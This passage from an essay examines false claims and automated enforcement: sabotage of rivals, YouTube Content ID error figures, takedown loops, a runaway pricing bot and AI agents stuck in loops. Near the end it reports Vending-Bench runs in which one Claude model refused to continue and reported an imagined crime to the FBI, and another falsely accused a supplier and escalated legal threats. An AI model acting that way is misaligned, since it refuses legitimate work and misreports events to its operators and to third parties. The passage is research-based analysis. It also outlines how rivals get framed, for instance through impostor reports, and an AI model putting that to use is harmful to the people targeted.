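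Plansky lost his whole shop over the positive reviews, because Amazon punishes sellers who buy praise. Negative reviews would only have reduced his sales. His appeal was also awkward, because Amazon asks suspended sellers for a "plan of action" explaining what caused the problem and how they will prevent it. A guilty seller can write one easily, but an innocent seller has nothing to confess and can't promise that a rival will stop. Amazon's code of conduct forbids sellers to attack one another's listings or ratings, but the company has to work out who bought the reviews before it can enforce that rule.

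On social media, attackers can hire someone to get a target's account banned. The technology site Motherboard reported in *Scammer Service Will Ban Anyone From Instagram for $60* (2021) that sellers were advertising bans in online forums. One technique was to give a verified account the target's name and photograph, then report the target as the impostor. Victims also received offers to restore their accounts for thousands of dollars.

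Instagram usually responds to worries about mass reporting by saying that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes something. In December 2021, its parent company, Meta, also announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists. But ignoring the number of reports protects a target only if the platform treats a hundred identical reports as one. If it judges each report separately and wrongly upholds one in 50, the chance that at least one of 100 false reports succeeds is about 87%. The impostor trick requires only one report if the fake evidence is good enough.

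### Why stricter penalties help saboteurs

The mildest response to fake activity is to ignore it. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that Deezer does not pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent. If Deezer does nothing else, a saboteur who sends bots to a rival's song gains nothing, because the rival keeps the income from real listeners.

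But a cheat doesn't lose much either. Smith's bots earned about 38 times the price of their subscriptions. If a service had only discarded the fake plays it found, it would have had to find more than 97% of them before a bot earned less than its subscription fee. His other costs, such as cloud computers and songs, would lower that figure somewhat. A service is unlikely to find that many when the cheat is trying to hide them, so it needs a penalty larger than what the fake plays earned.

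In 2024, Spotify began charging labels and distributors for each track on which it finds flagrant artificial streaming. Distributors and the trade press put the charge at about €10 per track per month, for tracks with more than 90% artificial plays. A distributor can pass the charge on to the musician.

This penalty is severe for a scheme like Smith's. The indictment gives the number of his AI-made songs only as "hundreds of thousands." If he had 200,000, $12 million over about five years comes to $60 per song, or a dollar a month. Each time Spotify caught a song, a €10 charge would take most of a year's income from it. He could have reduced the number of charges by putting his plays on fewer songs, but then each song would have stood out more.

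Suppose somebody wants to harm a musician whose song gets 100 real plays a month. To push the artificial share past 90%, the attacker needs just over 900 fake plays. One of Smith's bots could produce those in a day and a half, for pennies, and the musician would owe €10 on a song that earns about 50 cents. A song with 100,000 real plays is much safer, since an attacker would need more than 900,000 fake ones, or about 47 bots running for a month. The 90% threshold therefore protects successful musicians well but does very little for obscure ones, who are also the least able to get a distributor's attention.

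Spotify advises musicians to avoid any service that guarantees plays. This is sensible because many musicians who buy fake plays may not realise they are fake. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, sellers of bot plays present them as a valid way to build a following. But the advice doesn't help a musician when a rival buys fake plays of that musician's songs.

A larger penalty also lets an extortionist demand more. Suppose a website earns $4,000 a month from adverts and its owner expects a suspension to last three months. If he thinks the attack has an even chance of working, paying anything up to $6,000 looks cheaper than refusing. If Google only discarded the fake clicks, he could ignore the threat. *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the Copyright Office is asking about ways to ban offenders permanently. A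 permanent ban might have stopped Smith in 2018, when he was moving from one distributor to the next, but it would also be the most valuable penalty for an attacker to trigger against someone else.

### Telling the culprit from the victim

A platform can escape this dilemma only as far as it can work out who ordered the fake activity. It can seldom tell from its traffic records. Denials don't help much either, because an innocent musician would write much the same email as Smith, who asked for proof, asked how to appeal, and said that he had "worked with promotion companies who claim to be legitimate".

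Conspicuous fake activity is a useful clue that someone may have framed the account holder. Smith spread his plays thinly to avoid attention, whereas the AdSense extortionist promised an enormous burst of traffic and Plansky's 16 reviews arrived in one night. A platform that punishes the most obvious fakes will catch clumsy cheats, but also many people who were framed. The clue is weak on its own, since a cheat who knew about it could add an obvious burst to look like a victim.

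How long the fake plays have continued is better evidence of who is behind them. A saboteur has little reason to send a rival money for years, so a musician who has collected royalties on bot plays since 2019 is probably not the victim of an attack. The first month of fake plays is much weaker evidence, and that is when an automatic penalty does the most harm to innocent people.

The strongest evidence shows who controls the bots. Prosecutors had Smith's emails, in which he discussed the bots and asked for more songs to hide them. They also traced his royalties to a bank account he controlled, then to the debit card company, and then to the subscriptions that generated more royalties. A streaming service can't read a customer's email or bank statements, but it can see the card numbers on its accounts, and the first digits identify the issuer. Thousands of supposed families paying with company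 cards from the same issuer, and playing the same unknown artists, would have been worth investigating. The indictment does not mention whether any service checked.

A platform can detect a scheme most easily when both sides of the scheme use the platform. YouTube could link Pirate Monitor's takedown notices to the uploads they named because it held records of both. Amazon can likewise check what else a suspicious reviewer has praised or bought. Google has less evidence when the bots come from rented machines around the world and the ransom demand arrives by email. The site's owner can help by forwarding the demand before the traffic starts, although a dishonest owner could have written it himself.

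Platforms could therefore require less evidence to withhold money than to punish someone. Suspicious traffic is enough to justify withholding payment for those plays or clicks, which removes the profit and costs a framed target very little. Charges, frozen balances and bans should require evidence that ties the account holder to the bots. When Smith blamed promotion companies, the streaming service could have asked for their names and invoices. This test works only on people who say they hired a promoter, because a musician whose rival bought the plays has no invoice to show.

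## How often claims are wrong: platform figures, coded samples and test uploads

The cases so far show how people make false claims, but not how common false claims are. The available figures differ widely, but all of them could be accurate because each is a share of something different. On YouTube, uploaders dispute about 0.5% of Content ID claims. Researchers who read takedown requests to Google one at a time found reasons for doubt in 28% of one sample and 70% of another. When another team uploaded classical recordings that anyone may use, Content ID claimed 45% of them.

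### Disputes on YouTube

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to the company figures in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or about one in 195. They won 67.42% of those disputes, about 8.7 million, or 0.35% of all claims.

Nobody ruled on the 8.7 million claims, so that 0.35% is not an error rate. YouTube counts a dispute as a success for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't reply within 30 days. A label that ignores a dispute over a video worth 40 cents therefore loses it, even if the claim was valid. Arnórsson and colleagues summarise an experiment with Beethoven's music in which Berkowitz (2023) looked at 29 disputed claims. The claimants defended none of them, releasing eight and letting the other 21 lapse. A failed dispute doesn't show that the claim was valid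 either, because the claimant is the one who rejects it.

Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* questions whether a 30-day wait should count as a win for the uploader. It also notes that claimants evidently don't reject every dispute automatically, contrary to what many people believe.

The other 2.49 billion claims are a bigger problem, because nobody disputed them. Suppose a mother posts her daughter's piano recital, and a music publisher claims the Beethoven sonata. The video stays up, and YouTube's help page *Learn about Content ID claims* says that claims "usually don't impact your channel". If she earns nothing from adverts, she loses no money, so she ignores the claim. Her neighbour posts a holiday video with a pop song in the background and ignores the record label's claim, because he knows he has no licence. YouTube's figures count both the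 publisher's false claim and the label's valid one as undisputed.

Some false claims never reach anyone with a reason to dispute them. MediaMuv's claims went to people who had used the songs in their videos, many of whom presumably had no rights of their own to defend.

The size of this gap matters a great deal. If every claim that uploaders got lifted was wrong, then:

share of claims that are wrong = share of claims lifted ÷ chance that a wrong claim gets lifted

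YouTube's figures give the share lifted, 0.35%. Nobody knows the chance that a wrong claim gets lifted, and the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders get lifted | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| One in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
| One in 50 | 433 million | 17% |
| One in 100 | 866 million | 35% |

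The last row is hard to believe, since it would mean that a third of all claims are wrong. The first row is no more plausible, since it assumes that everyone who receives a wrong claim notices it, objects and wins.

The dispute rate also depends on how much work a dispute takes. If every uploader had an AI agent that automatically disputed every claim, the rate would rise to 100%, but the claims would be no more or less accurate than before.

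### Why uploaders stay silent

YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a good sign. When YouTube published its first figures in 2021, its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* highlighted "low levels of disputes relative to total claims", especially for the tools that find matches automatically. The company has since argued that disputes are rare but give uploaders "real recourse" when they need it.

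YouTube also compares automatic claims with manual ones, which some rights holders can make when Content ID misses a video. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97% of manual claims and 0.42% of automatic ones. YouTube attributes the difference to years of tuning its software, which may be part of the reason. But the videos that Content ID misses include those that use a song only briefly, and someone who used three seconds of a song has a better argument than someone who used all of it. The manual claims may therefore involve cases that are harder for people and software alike.

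The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was unimpressed by the 2021 figures. It argued that ordinary users lack the time and money to lobby YouTube for changes, and can't leave in protest because YouTube is "the only game in town". Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes an EFF white paper which says that people who depend on the site for their audience give up advertising income and repeatedly re-edit lawful videos to avoid endangering their accounts.

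Both explanations are probably right about some uploaders. YouTube's fits the man with the pop song, and EFF's fits people who earn their living from their channels. Neither fits the mother with the recital video, who has nothing to gain from a dispute.

YouTube's detailed figures for the second half of 2023 give EFF some support. Claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and 94% of the uploaders gave up at that point. Appealing meant risking a strike on the channel. A claimant that answers an appeal with a removal request can schedule the removal for seven days later, and the uploader can avoid the strike by backing down before then. Of the 81,833 appeals that failed, 84% ended when the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video.

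Some of those uploaders no doubt realised they were wrong. But an uploader with a good case and a valuable channel faces the same threat, and the figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

Claimants also back down on appeal. TorrentFreak reports that in 2025, uploaders who appealed a rejected dispute won 75% of the time. In each of these cases, the claimant had already reviewed the dispute once and upheld the claim. The people who appeal are a small and determined group, so the figure doesn't mean that 75% of all rejections are mistaken. Still, a claimant's rejection of a dispute is clearly not very reliable evidence that the claim is right.

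Almost no claims reach a judge. In 2025, uploaders pursued 10,698 claims to the point where the claimant had to sue or let the video return. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, which is at most one in about 23 million of all claims.

Uploaders also dispute more often when they have more to lose. Companies use YouTube's enterprise form to remove videos rather than redirect the income from them. In the second half of 2023, uploaders sent counter-notices against 1.5% of those removals, compared with a dispute rate of 0.41% for Content ID claims, even though a counter-notice requires more of them than a dispute. Companies may use the two tools on different kinds of video, which could explain part of the gap.

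Objections can be wrong as well. YouTube passed on only 21.4% of the counter-notices it received for removals in that half-year. It rejects those that lack a required detail or don't explain why the uploader had a right to use the material, and it gives "I gave credit to the copyright owner" as an example of a bad explanation.

### False requests that YouTube catches

YouTube does judge some requests itself, because a team reviews what comes in through the public webform. Here is what happened to the videos named in those requests between July and December 2023:

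| Outcome | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| YouTube removed the video | 86.30% |
| Invalid request, such as a trademark complaint or one with missing details | 6.48% |
| Abuse, meaning that the sender had probably lied about owning the work | 6.17% |
| Fair use or a similar exception might apply | 0.42% |
| Other | 0.63% |

The abuse came from people who posed as someone else, tried to suppress criticism, or wanted a competitor's video removed. YouTube also lists "backdaters", who pretend they made a video before its real creator did.

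The rate of attempted abuse through the webform was more than ten times the rate across YouTube's other removal tools, which fewer people can use. YouTube uses this comparison to justify restricting its more powerful tools. TorrentFreak reports that in 2025 the abuse rate for webform requests was still above 6% and more than ten times the rate for the other tools.

Unlike the dispute rate, this figure reflects a decision by someone other than the claimant. But it includes only the abuse that YouTube recognised. Christopher Brady's ransom notices and Nicholas Minor's fake Bungie notices both worked at first, so they would have appeared among the removals in a table like this one. If the reviewers are usually right when they call a request abusive, the true rate is higher than 6%.

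The tenfold gap is also hard to interpret. YouTube recorded an abuse rate of 0.00% for the enterprise form. That may be because the firms that use it never lie about ownership, or because YouTube's reviewers trust them more and look less closely. The comparison also leaves out Content ID claims, because they are not removal requests. A scheme like MediaMuv's would therefore not change the figures, even though MediaMuv took far more money than anyone known to have abused the webform.

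### Requests that researchers read by hand

Outsiders can check claims if they can see them. Google and a few other companies send copies of their takedown notices to Lumen, a public archive. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, took a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that the archive received between May and October 2013. With a team of law students, they compared the work named in each request with the page targeted for removal. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search, and software appeared to have sent every one in the sample.

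They found reasons to question 28.4% of the requests. Some requests had more than one problem:

- In 4.2%, the page clearly didn't contain the work that the sender named.
- In 15.4%, the request may not have met the law's basic requirements, usually because it didn't identify the work or the infringing material clearly enough.
- In 7.3%, the material might have been fair use. Many of these requests concerned remixes, mashups and cover versions.
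- In 2.3%, the complaint was about something other than copyright.

The mismatches often came from careless keyword searches. A request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a copy of the film *The House of Usher*, and one for the television series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Another, for the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, targeted the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent". If 4.2% of all 108 million requests had the same fault, about 4.5 million requests in six months targeted the wrong material. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from 2 million to 7 million.

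Some of these errors did little harm. A request about Paramount's *An Officer and a Gentleman* targeted a copy of *Anchorman*, which Paramount also owned, so the company could have had it removed with a correct notice. MarkMonitor, a firm that sends notices for other companies, made more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012, so there was nothing left to take down. More than two-thirds of the requests in the sample targeted torrent and file-search sites, where a wrongly claimed film is still quite likely to be an unauthorised copy of somebody else's.

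Urban and colleagues say that the 28.4% of requests they found questionable needed a human check, not that all of them were invalid, so this figure isn't an error rate either. A court might have rejected many of the fair use arguments. On the other hand, in the 26% of cases where the material was gone or inaccessible, the researchers assumed that the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the requests it had rejected. The researchers think they probably undercounted the flaws.

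A separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search was worse. Urban and colleagues had serious doubts about 70.2% of them. But one person had sent more than half of the sample, and all of that person's requests concerned subjects that a copyright notice doesn't cover. Without them, the share falls to 36.8%. That is the better figure for ordinary senders, while 70.2% is the better figure for what Google's staff had to deal with. (The study also gives 36.8% for something unrelated, the share of requests in the main sample that didn't name the copyright owner. The researchers did not count that as a fault.)

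Individuals and small businesses, not automated systems, sent most of the image requests. Even with the most prolific sender excluded, nearly one request in six had a subject-matter problem and one in nine had a fair use problem. In the 2017 update of their study, Urban and colleagues report mistakes "made by both 'bots' and humans".

The automated requests mostly targeted sites full of pirated films and music. The image requests mostly concerned pictures on social media, blogs and personal websites, where it is much harder to tell whether someone has permission or a fair use defence. Because of this difference, the two samples don't show that people are less accurate than software. To compare them fairly, a researcher would have to give both the same pages.

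In an earlier study, Urban and Laura Quilter read 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people wrote and sent most notices individually. They found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31%, and nearly 10% failed to meet the legal requirements. By this rough comparison, notices were no better before automation than in 2013. The big change was in volume, with 28.4% of 108 million requests amounting to about 30 million doubtful ones in six months.

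The 2013 percentages can't be assumed to hold for today's notices, because Google Search now gets far more takedown requests and both the senders and their software have changed.

### Test uploads

A researcher who reads a notice still has to guess whether the sender owns the work, but a researcher who runs a test knows the answer in advance. In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text by Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. She then complained to them, posing as the copyright owner, and seven took it down. Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren later ran similar tests on hosting sites in Israel. These experiments measure how often false notices succeed, not how often people send them.

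The largest test of Content ID is the audit by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues. Their analysis is unfinished, so all the figures here are preliminary. Bechtold presented the work at a conference in August 2025, and the law professor Rebecca Tushnet published her notes on the talk and the audience's questions (Tushnet 2025, in *IPSC*).

The team uploaded more than 10,000 videos and kept them private so that only YouTube's software would examine them. One group contained 4,000 commercial tracks from Spotify, both popular and obscure. Another contained about 790 classical recordings. The compositions were out of copyright, and the performers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them. YouTube's rules don't allow anyone to claim such recordings through Content ID, so every claim on them was false.

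When Content ID claimed a commercial track, it identified the right song 97.9% of the time, according to Arnórsson and colleagues. But it claimed about 45% of the classical recordings too.

Content ID can recognise music very well and still make a false claim. Suppose a pianist records Beethoven's "Moonlight" Sonata and gives the recording away, but a record label has already supplied its own recording of the sonata as a reference file. Because the two pianists play the same notes on similar instruments, Content ID can mistake one performance for the other and make a claim for a label that has no rights to the free recording. Alternatively, a publisher may have falsely told YouTube that it owns the sonata itself. Content ID then recognises the sonata correctly but makes a claim for a publisher that owns nothing. Better recognition software might fix the first error, but it would find more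 recordings for the publisher to claim wrongly.

The public summary of Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert's audit in *Out of Tune* blames the false claims on "copyright trolls". Bechtold told the conference that one claimant, which says it represents composers, made three times as many claims as Universal, the next most frequent. In the 2026 draft, that claimant made somewhat more than twice as many as the next, and about a fifth of all claims on the classical recordings. The authors believe this claimant is asserting rights it doesn't have.

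They may be right, but the pattern doesn't show intent. An organisation with a badly kept catalogue could produce just as many false claims as a dishonest one. Someone in the audience also objected to the word "troll", since a troll enforces real rights too aggressively, and a claimant with no rights would be a fraudster. That one claimant made only a fifth of the claims. Some of the others came from major labels, probably because Content ID confused one recording with another.

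The claims on these recordings can also stay in place for a long time. Bechtold suggested that users may not complain because they lose only a share of the revenue. If so, YouTube's dispute figures are least informative for the recordings the audit found most at risk of false claims.

Content ID made the opposite error with the commercial tracks, claiming only 54.6% of them although every one had an owner. It claimed about 90% of the tracks from the three major labels but only about half of the others. Most small labels rely on intermediaries, which usually take 20% to 30% of the revenue, according to Tushnet's notes. Some labels may have decided that claiming tracks isn't worth the trouble. Tushnet also wondered whether some of the obscure tracks belonged to Spotify, which might not care whether anyone used them on YouTube.

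When a song's owner hasn't claimed it, someone else can claim it falsely. MediaMuv looked for unclaimed songs, and the audit suggests that many remain.

The team also tested whether Content ID accounts for national differences in copyright. A piece published in 1925 by a composer who died in 1960 is free to use in the United States, where the copyright lasted 95 years from publication, but protected in the European Union until the end of 2030. A claimant should therefore limit its claim to the countries where the copyright still applies. Bechtold reported that 60% of claims on such pieces covered the whole world. The 2026 draft puts the share that wrongly covered the United States at about half, a figure that may change again before publication.

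The audit tested only whether a copyright existed and whether anyone could claim the recording. It didn't test criticism, parody or other fair uses, or videos whose makers had paid for a licence. Classical music is also an unusually hard case, because thousands of people record the same few hundred pieces. Content ID probably makes far fewer false claims on a new pop song, which usually has one well-known recording.

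### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The main figures differ in what they are a share of, what they treat as wrong, and who made the decision:

| Figure | A share of | What counts as wrong | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | Content ID claims in 2025 | The claimant gave way or didn't reply | The claimant |
| 6.17% | Videos named in YouTube's public webform, late 2023 | The sender had probably lied about ownership | YouTube's reviewers |
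| 28.4% | Takedown requests in the Lumen archive, 2013 | The request had a visible flaw or raised a legal question | Urban and colleagues |
| 70.2% | Requests to Google Image Search, 2013 | The request had a visible flaw or raised a legal question | Urban and colleagues |
| 45% | Test uploads of free classical recordings | Anyone claimed the recording | The audit team, before uploading |

The 45% figure is the easiest to misread because it is a share of uploads, while the others are shares of claims or requests. It does not mean that 45% of Content ID claims are false. Calculating the share of false claims from it would require knowing how many uploads use recordings of this kind.

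Suppose free recordings make up 1% of YouTube's music uploads, and the other 99% use commercial tracks. Out of 10,000 uploads, Content ID would make false claims on 45 of the 100 free recordings. At the rate in the audit, it would also claim about 5,400 of the 9,900 commercial tracks. If all of those claims were valid, 0.8% of all claims would be false. If free recordings made up 10% of uploads, the false share would be 8%.

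The audit's 45% is therefore compatible with a very low overall error rate. But if even 0.8% of the claims in 2025 were wrong, that would be about 20 million wrong claims, more than twice as many as uploaders got lifted, and most of the victims would have been left without a remedy.

The average of 0.35%, 28.4% and 45% is about 25%, which doesn't describe any actual group of claims. Weighting the figures by volume wouldn't help, because Content ID's billions of claims would pull the average close to 0.35%, the figure that depends most on whether people bother to object.

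The number of errors also depends on whether one counts reference files or claims, because a single bad reference file, like the news channel's with the NASA footage, can produce thousands of false claims. The counts also don't measure damage. A request to remove a link to a dead website counts as much as one that takes down a shop's best-selling product in December.

YouTube could measure its error rate directly by drawing 1,000 Content ID claims at random, asking the claimants for proof of their rights, and asking the uploaders about licences and fair use. If 5% of the claims were false, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Outside researchers can't draw such a sample. Google didn't even include YouTube's takedown notices in the archive that Urban and colleagues used.

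## Loops and deadlocks between automated parties

Error rates treat each claim as a separate event. But when software answers software, one claim can set off the next, and a small disagreement can turn into thousands of actions. In the lunch example, the caterer's agent kept billing for the $300 that the marketplace kept refunding. An exchange becomes a claim loop when three conditions hold at once:

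- Each side reacts automatically to what the other does.
- Another round costs almost nothing.
- No rule makes a decision final.

Removing any one of these usually ends the loop. If a person had to approve each invoice for the lunch, she would question them by the second or third. If each refund claim cost $20, fifteen claims would use up the $300 at stake, although an agent that doesn't track its costs might continue anyway. If the marketplace refused to reopen the order, the caterer's agent could keep sending invoices, but nobody would have to answer them.

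A platform can limit repeats, recognise duplicates, make a decision final or call in a person. Most of these require it to notice that a new claim is about the same thing as an old one, which is often the hard part because each round can look slightly different.

### Five billion links

The largest exchange of this kind takes place on Google Search. Copyright owners hire firms whose software finds pirated books and films and reports the links, and Google's software removes most of them from the search results. In 2025 the senders reported more than 14 million links a day, or close to 10,000 a minute. TorrentFreak breaks down the year's total of just over five billion by outcome:

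| Google's response | Share | Links | What the report achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 54% | 2.7 billion | A link disappeared from the search results |
| Not in the index | 35% | Over 1.7 billion | Google blocked the address in case it turned up later |
| Already reported | 8% | About 400 million | Nothing |
| No action | 3% | About 150 million | Nothing, because Google saw a problem with the report |

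The 54% is the useful part, at least for copyright owners, though it includes any links that Google removed wrongly. The 8% is all repetition.

The 35% is harder to classify. Pirate sites open mirrors, which are copies of the site at new addresses, and change the structure of their links. The senders' software finds or predicts these addresses before Google has visited the pages. If a prediction is correct, the link never appears in the search results, which saves a round. TorrentFreak's figures don't separate these predictions from wrong ones, which add addresses to Google's blocklist that no page will ever use.

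Google's decision about a link is final, since reporting the same link again achieves nothing, but the same book can appear at other addresses. Most of the reports now concern shadow libraries, which offer pirated books and papers. Copyright owners asked Google to remove 784 million links to the three main domains of one such library, Anna's Archive, and Google removed 749 million, according to TorrentFreak. The site also uses separate subdomains for different countries. If each of the three domains had 20 subdomains, a single book would have 60 addresses, and a fourth domain would add 20 more at little cost to the site.

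Much of this volume would exist without a loop, however, because a site with millions of pages gives publishers millions of links to report even if its operators never react to a removal. Only the reports that follow a move to a new address belong to the loop, which Karaganis and Urban were already calling "an endless game of whack-a-mole" in 2015.

Deciding once about a whole domain would prevent more repetition than deciding about each link. Google could, for example, drop a domain from its results after a million valid reports. That would make sense for a site that offers almost only pirated books, but on a site where most pages are lawful, it would punish thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The pirates could also register another domain, so this would slow the loop but not end it.

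Google may already limit how much each sender can report. The largest sender, a Dutch company called Link-Busters, reported more than 3.2 billion links in 2025. Its volume levelled off around the middle of that year at 60 to 70 million links a week. TorrentFreak's *Google’s Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70 Million Takedowns Per Week* noted in June 2026 that this would fit a cap of 10 million a day. Google would neither confirm nor deny a cap, and Link-Busters may instead have reached the limit of its own software. Less than 1% of Link-Busters' links are duplicates or other errors, so a sender can evidently avoid nearly all repetition. A limit on duplicates would therefore target the waste better than a daily cap, which mostly restrains the busiest sender.

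The volume of takedown requests is still growing. *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* (Van der Sar) found that senders reported another 3.4 billion links between early May and early December 2026, or about 16 million a day. November's top sender was Aylo, which owns Pornhub. Most of the links it reported weren't in Google's index, so those reports blocked pages before they could appear in search results.

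### Notices about notices

Lumen, the public archive of takedown notices, was known as Chilling Effects until 2015. In January 2013, its copies of notices sent to Google started a loop. On 7 January, the film studio Fox asked Google to remove 990 pages, and the archive published a copy of the notice. On 25 January, Fox reported 2,953 more links. Collier pointed out in *Movie studios don’t want you to know about their Google takedowns* that one of these links led to the archive's copy of the earlier notice.

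*Movie Studios Want Google to Take Down Their Own Takedown Request* (Ernesto, 2013) blames the software that the studios used to find pirated films for their reports of archived takedown notices. An archived notice is easy to mistake for a pirate site's index, because it names a film and lists places to download it. When the software reports one, the archive publishes that new notice too, which gives the software another page to report. NBC Universal, Lionsgate and Microsoft had also reported archived notices.

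Google stopped the loop early by refusing the requests, and it had apparently put the archive on a list of exempt sites. By Collier's count, copyright owners had targeted the archive 400 times since April 2011, at a time when Google was receiving nearly 20 million requests a month. Each archived copy had a new address, so a simple check for duplicates would have missed these notices, but the exemption worked because it covered the whole archive.

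In January 2015, the archive went further and removed itself from Google's search results (Techdirt, *Chilling Effects On Chilling Effects As DMCA Archive Deletes Self From Google*, 2015). That left nothing in the results for the studios' software to report, but it also made false claims harder to find. Reporters at TorrentFreak (2015) searched the archive every week for inaccurate notices, mostly through Google because the archive's own search tool was unreliable.

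In a German dispute, a company obtained an order against search results that linked its name to suspected fraud. Google removed the results but replaced them with a link to the archived request, which listed the same web addresses. The Higher Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to remove that link too, reasoning that it made no difference whether readers needed one click or two (TorrentFreak, 2017). If Google had archived the new order and linked to it, the company would have faced the same problem again. To prevent this, such an order has to cover later links to the same material as well as the link in dispute.

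### Claims that block each other

Automated claims can also produce a deadlock, in which they stop one another from taking effect. The game critic Jim Sterling caused one on purpose in 2016. Viewers paid for Sterling's YouTube videos through the funding site Patreon, so Sterling ran no adverts on them. But the videos used clips from games, and companies that claimed the videos through Content ID could run adverts on them anyway.

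Sterling responded by provoking more claims. *YouTube Game Critic Jim Sterling Creatively Dodges Third-Party Monetization On His Videos* (Gutelle, 2016) describes a video about Nintendo's *Star Fox* that also included clips from games by Konami, Sony and Take-Two, and a song owned by the Warner Music Group. Warner tried to run adverts because of the song, but Sterling told Kotaku that it couldn't because Nintendo and Take-Two had set their claims to block adverts. Sterling had discovered the trick by accident a few months earlier, when claims from Sony and Konami conflicted on another video.

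A deadlock wastes less effort than a loop because nobody has to do anything to keep it going. For the same reason, it attracts less attention and can last indefinitely. The deadlock suited Sterling, but someone who relied on advertising would have lost the income from the video, and no claimant would have received it. YouTube now holds the advertising money during a dispute, but that wouldn't have helped, because Sterling's claimants had chosen different settings in advance and had no dispute with each other.

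A rule for combining the settings would have prevented the deadlock. For example, YouTube could have given Warner a share of the income for its song and left the rest unclaimed. A rule that lets any one claimant switch off the adverts is also open to abuse. A dishonest rival with access to Content ID could cut off a channel's income with false claims without collecting any money itself, so investigators would have no payments to trace.

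### The $23 million book

Two Amazon sellers got into a loop in 2011 without making any claims at all. Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts how a colleague in his biology lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page over the following days and worked out the formulas that the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using:

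- profnath's price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price
- bordeebook's price = 1.270589 × profnath's price

The first formula kept profnath's price slightly below its competitor's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book, which would explain the second formula. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings, so it could attract a buyer at a higher price, order profnath's copy and keep the difference. Each formula was reasonable by itself, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day, which doubled it roughly every three days.

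The book's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's software followed with $134.97. Under the same formulas, the price would have taken about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to the peak, so the sellers may well have ignored the book for weeks.

Recognising duplicates wouldn't have helped, because every price was new. A limit on repeats would have worked well. If bordeebook's software had required a person's approval after ten automatic increases in a row, a price that began at $134.97 would have stopped at about $1,455. A maximum price would have been even simpler.

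### AI agents that cannot stop

The sellers' programs could only multiply numbers. AI agents can read a reply and change their approach, which should make them better at getting out of a loop. But early tests showed that their conversations could also create loops.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) tested whether AI models could run a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate the machine, and ordered stock by email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, earned the most on average. In its shortest run, however, it tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, failed, and eventually declared the business closed. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 daily fee continued. The model complained of unauthorised charges and then wrote to the FBI's internet crime centre to report an "ongoing automated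 cyber financial crime". In a later message, it claimed that $24 had been stolen.

The test software automatically reminded the model to continue whenever it replied without using a tool. Claude answered that the business was dead and refused to continue, and the software sent the reminder again. The run ended almost 700 messages after the first refusal, with an empty reply from Claude. A person who read the emails could have explained that the delivery was late. A working way to close the business would also have ended the argument, because the fee would have stopped.

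The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely claimed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, because it had checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived. It emailed the supplier every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, of which only $272.50 was the price of the goods. An enforcer that compared the emails by their wording would have treated each day's email as a new claim. Grouping them by order number would have produced a single claim, which the delivery record would have settled.

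OpenAI's o3-mini got into a simpler loop. In its worst run, it stopped using its tools correctly and only wrote that it was moving on to the next day. Each time the software reminded it to use its tools, the model wrote much the same sentence again, for about 1,300 messages, until the test reached its limit of 2,000. That limit was far too high. The replies were so similar that a check for duplicates could have caught the problem within a few rounds.

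Some failures were temporary. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped running its business, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again. All of these models are now several generations old, and the tests have become longer and more competitive. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version, in which several agents run competing machines. Newer agents still repeat themselves, though less dramatically. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found agents restating information they already had and fetching the same thing twice. The paper counts both as avoidable waste but puts detours in a separate category, because an agent sometimes has to explore before it can tell which routes are unnecessary.

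Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to start loops between agents. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage and control of a computer, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks on the chat service Discord. The idea for the loop experiment came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down. A person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

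The researchers then made four attempts with the same two agents, Ash and Flux, which both ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. *Agents of Chaos* reports what happened:

| What a researcher asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Ash should check its files until nothing had changed | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
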